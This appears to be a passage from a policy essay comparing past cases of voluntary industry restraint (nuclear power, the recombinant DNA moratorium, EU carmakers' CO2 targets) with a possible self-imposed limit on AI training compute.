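King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with American nuclear power, where operators regulated themselves through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, considered it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The nuclear industry had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and regulation had weakened the competition between them. The institute could also call on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". It twice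 gave the commission its own assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

### The pause in recombinant DNA research

Biologists observed a voluntary limit on some genetic experiments in 1974–75. They had recently learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would combine DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, with DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria.

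There is no well-known case of a laboratory breaking the moratorium. It lasted about seven months, until scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines for the laboratories it paid for.

Restraint was much easier for these biologists than it would be for AI companies. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and most depended on public funders that could withhold money. The letter left them free to do other research and called for the meeting that would decide what happened next. A scientist who ignored it would have had trouble benefiting, because publishing the results would have revealed the breach, whereas an AI company can profit from a model without telling anyone that it exists.

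### Which conditions AI developers meet

There are too few cases to tell exactly which conditions matter, because the successes differ from the failures in several ways at once. Andrew King's list of conditions, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, includes outside pressure, impartial checks and a forum for changing the rules. The list fits the nuclear industry well, and the carmakers' record suggests adding a separate target for each company.

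Frontier developers don't yet face a credible threat of a legal cap on training compute if they fail to agree on a limit themselves. The European Commission told carmakers in advance which failure would lead it to propose a law. No government has given AI companies a comparable warning, and the White House accord doesn't contain one.

Frontier AI developers could easily have individual targets. Each training run belongs to an identifiable company, so even an industry-wide growth limit would determine how large each signatory's next run could be. The companies would only have to avoid a shared compute budget, which would recreate the carmakers' problem of a collective target without individual ones. So far, no frontier developer has accepted an individual target for compute growth.

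Voluntary limits on training compute also lack sanctions. Signatories could agree in advance to pay into a research fund for every 10% by which a run exceeds the limit, much as carmakers in the EU pay for each gram of CO2 per kilometre above their target. A court might enforce such a contract, but only if the agreement was legal. The payment would also have to exceed what a company expects to gain from a better model.

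AI companies already have some outside checking, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has asked METR to certify a compute total. King and Lenox could study chemical companies only because the government required facilities to report their emissions. No comparable public data exist for training compute, so independent researchers couldn't test whether a limit had any effect.

The small number of AI companies is more encouraging, since a handful of American developers do most of the largest training runs, compared with roughly 180 members in the chemical association. But these developers compete much harder than the nuclear operators did, and any arrangement among them would not include Chinese developers. The European Commission brought Japanese and Korean carmakers into the same bargain partly because it set the rules for a market they all wanted to sell in. No single government has that much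 influence over both American and Chinese AI developers.

A growth limit also lacks the short duration and clear next step that helped the biologists. It could have both if developers adopted it for one year and set a date at the start for deciding what should replace it. They would also have to agree on what evidence to base that decision on.
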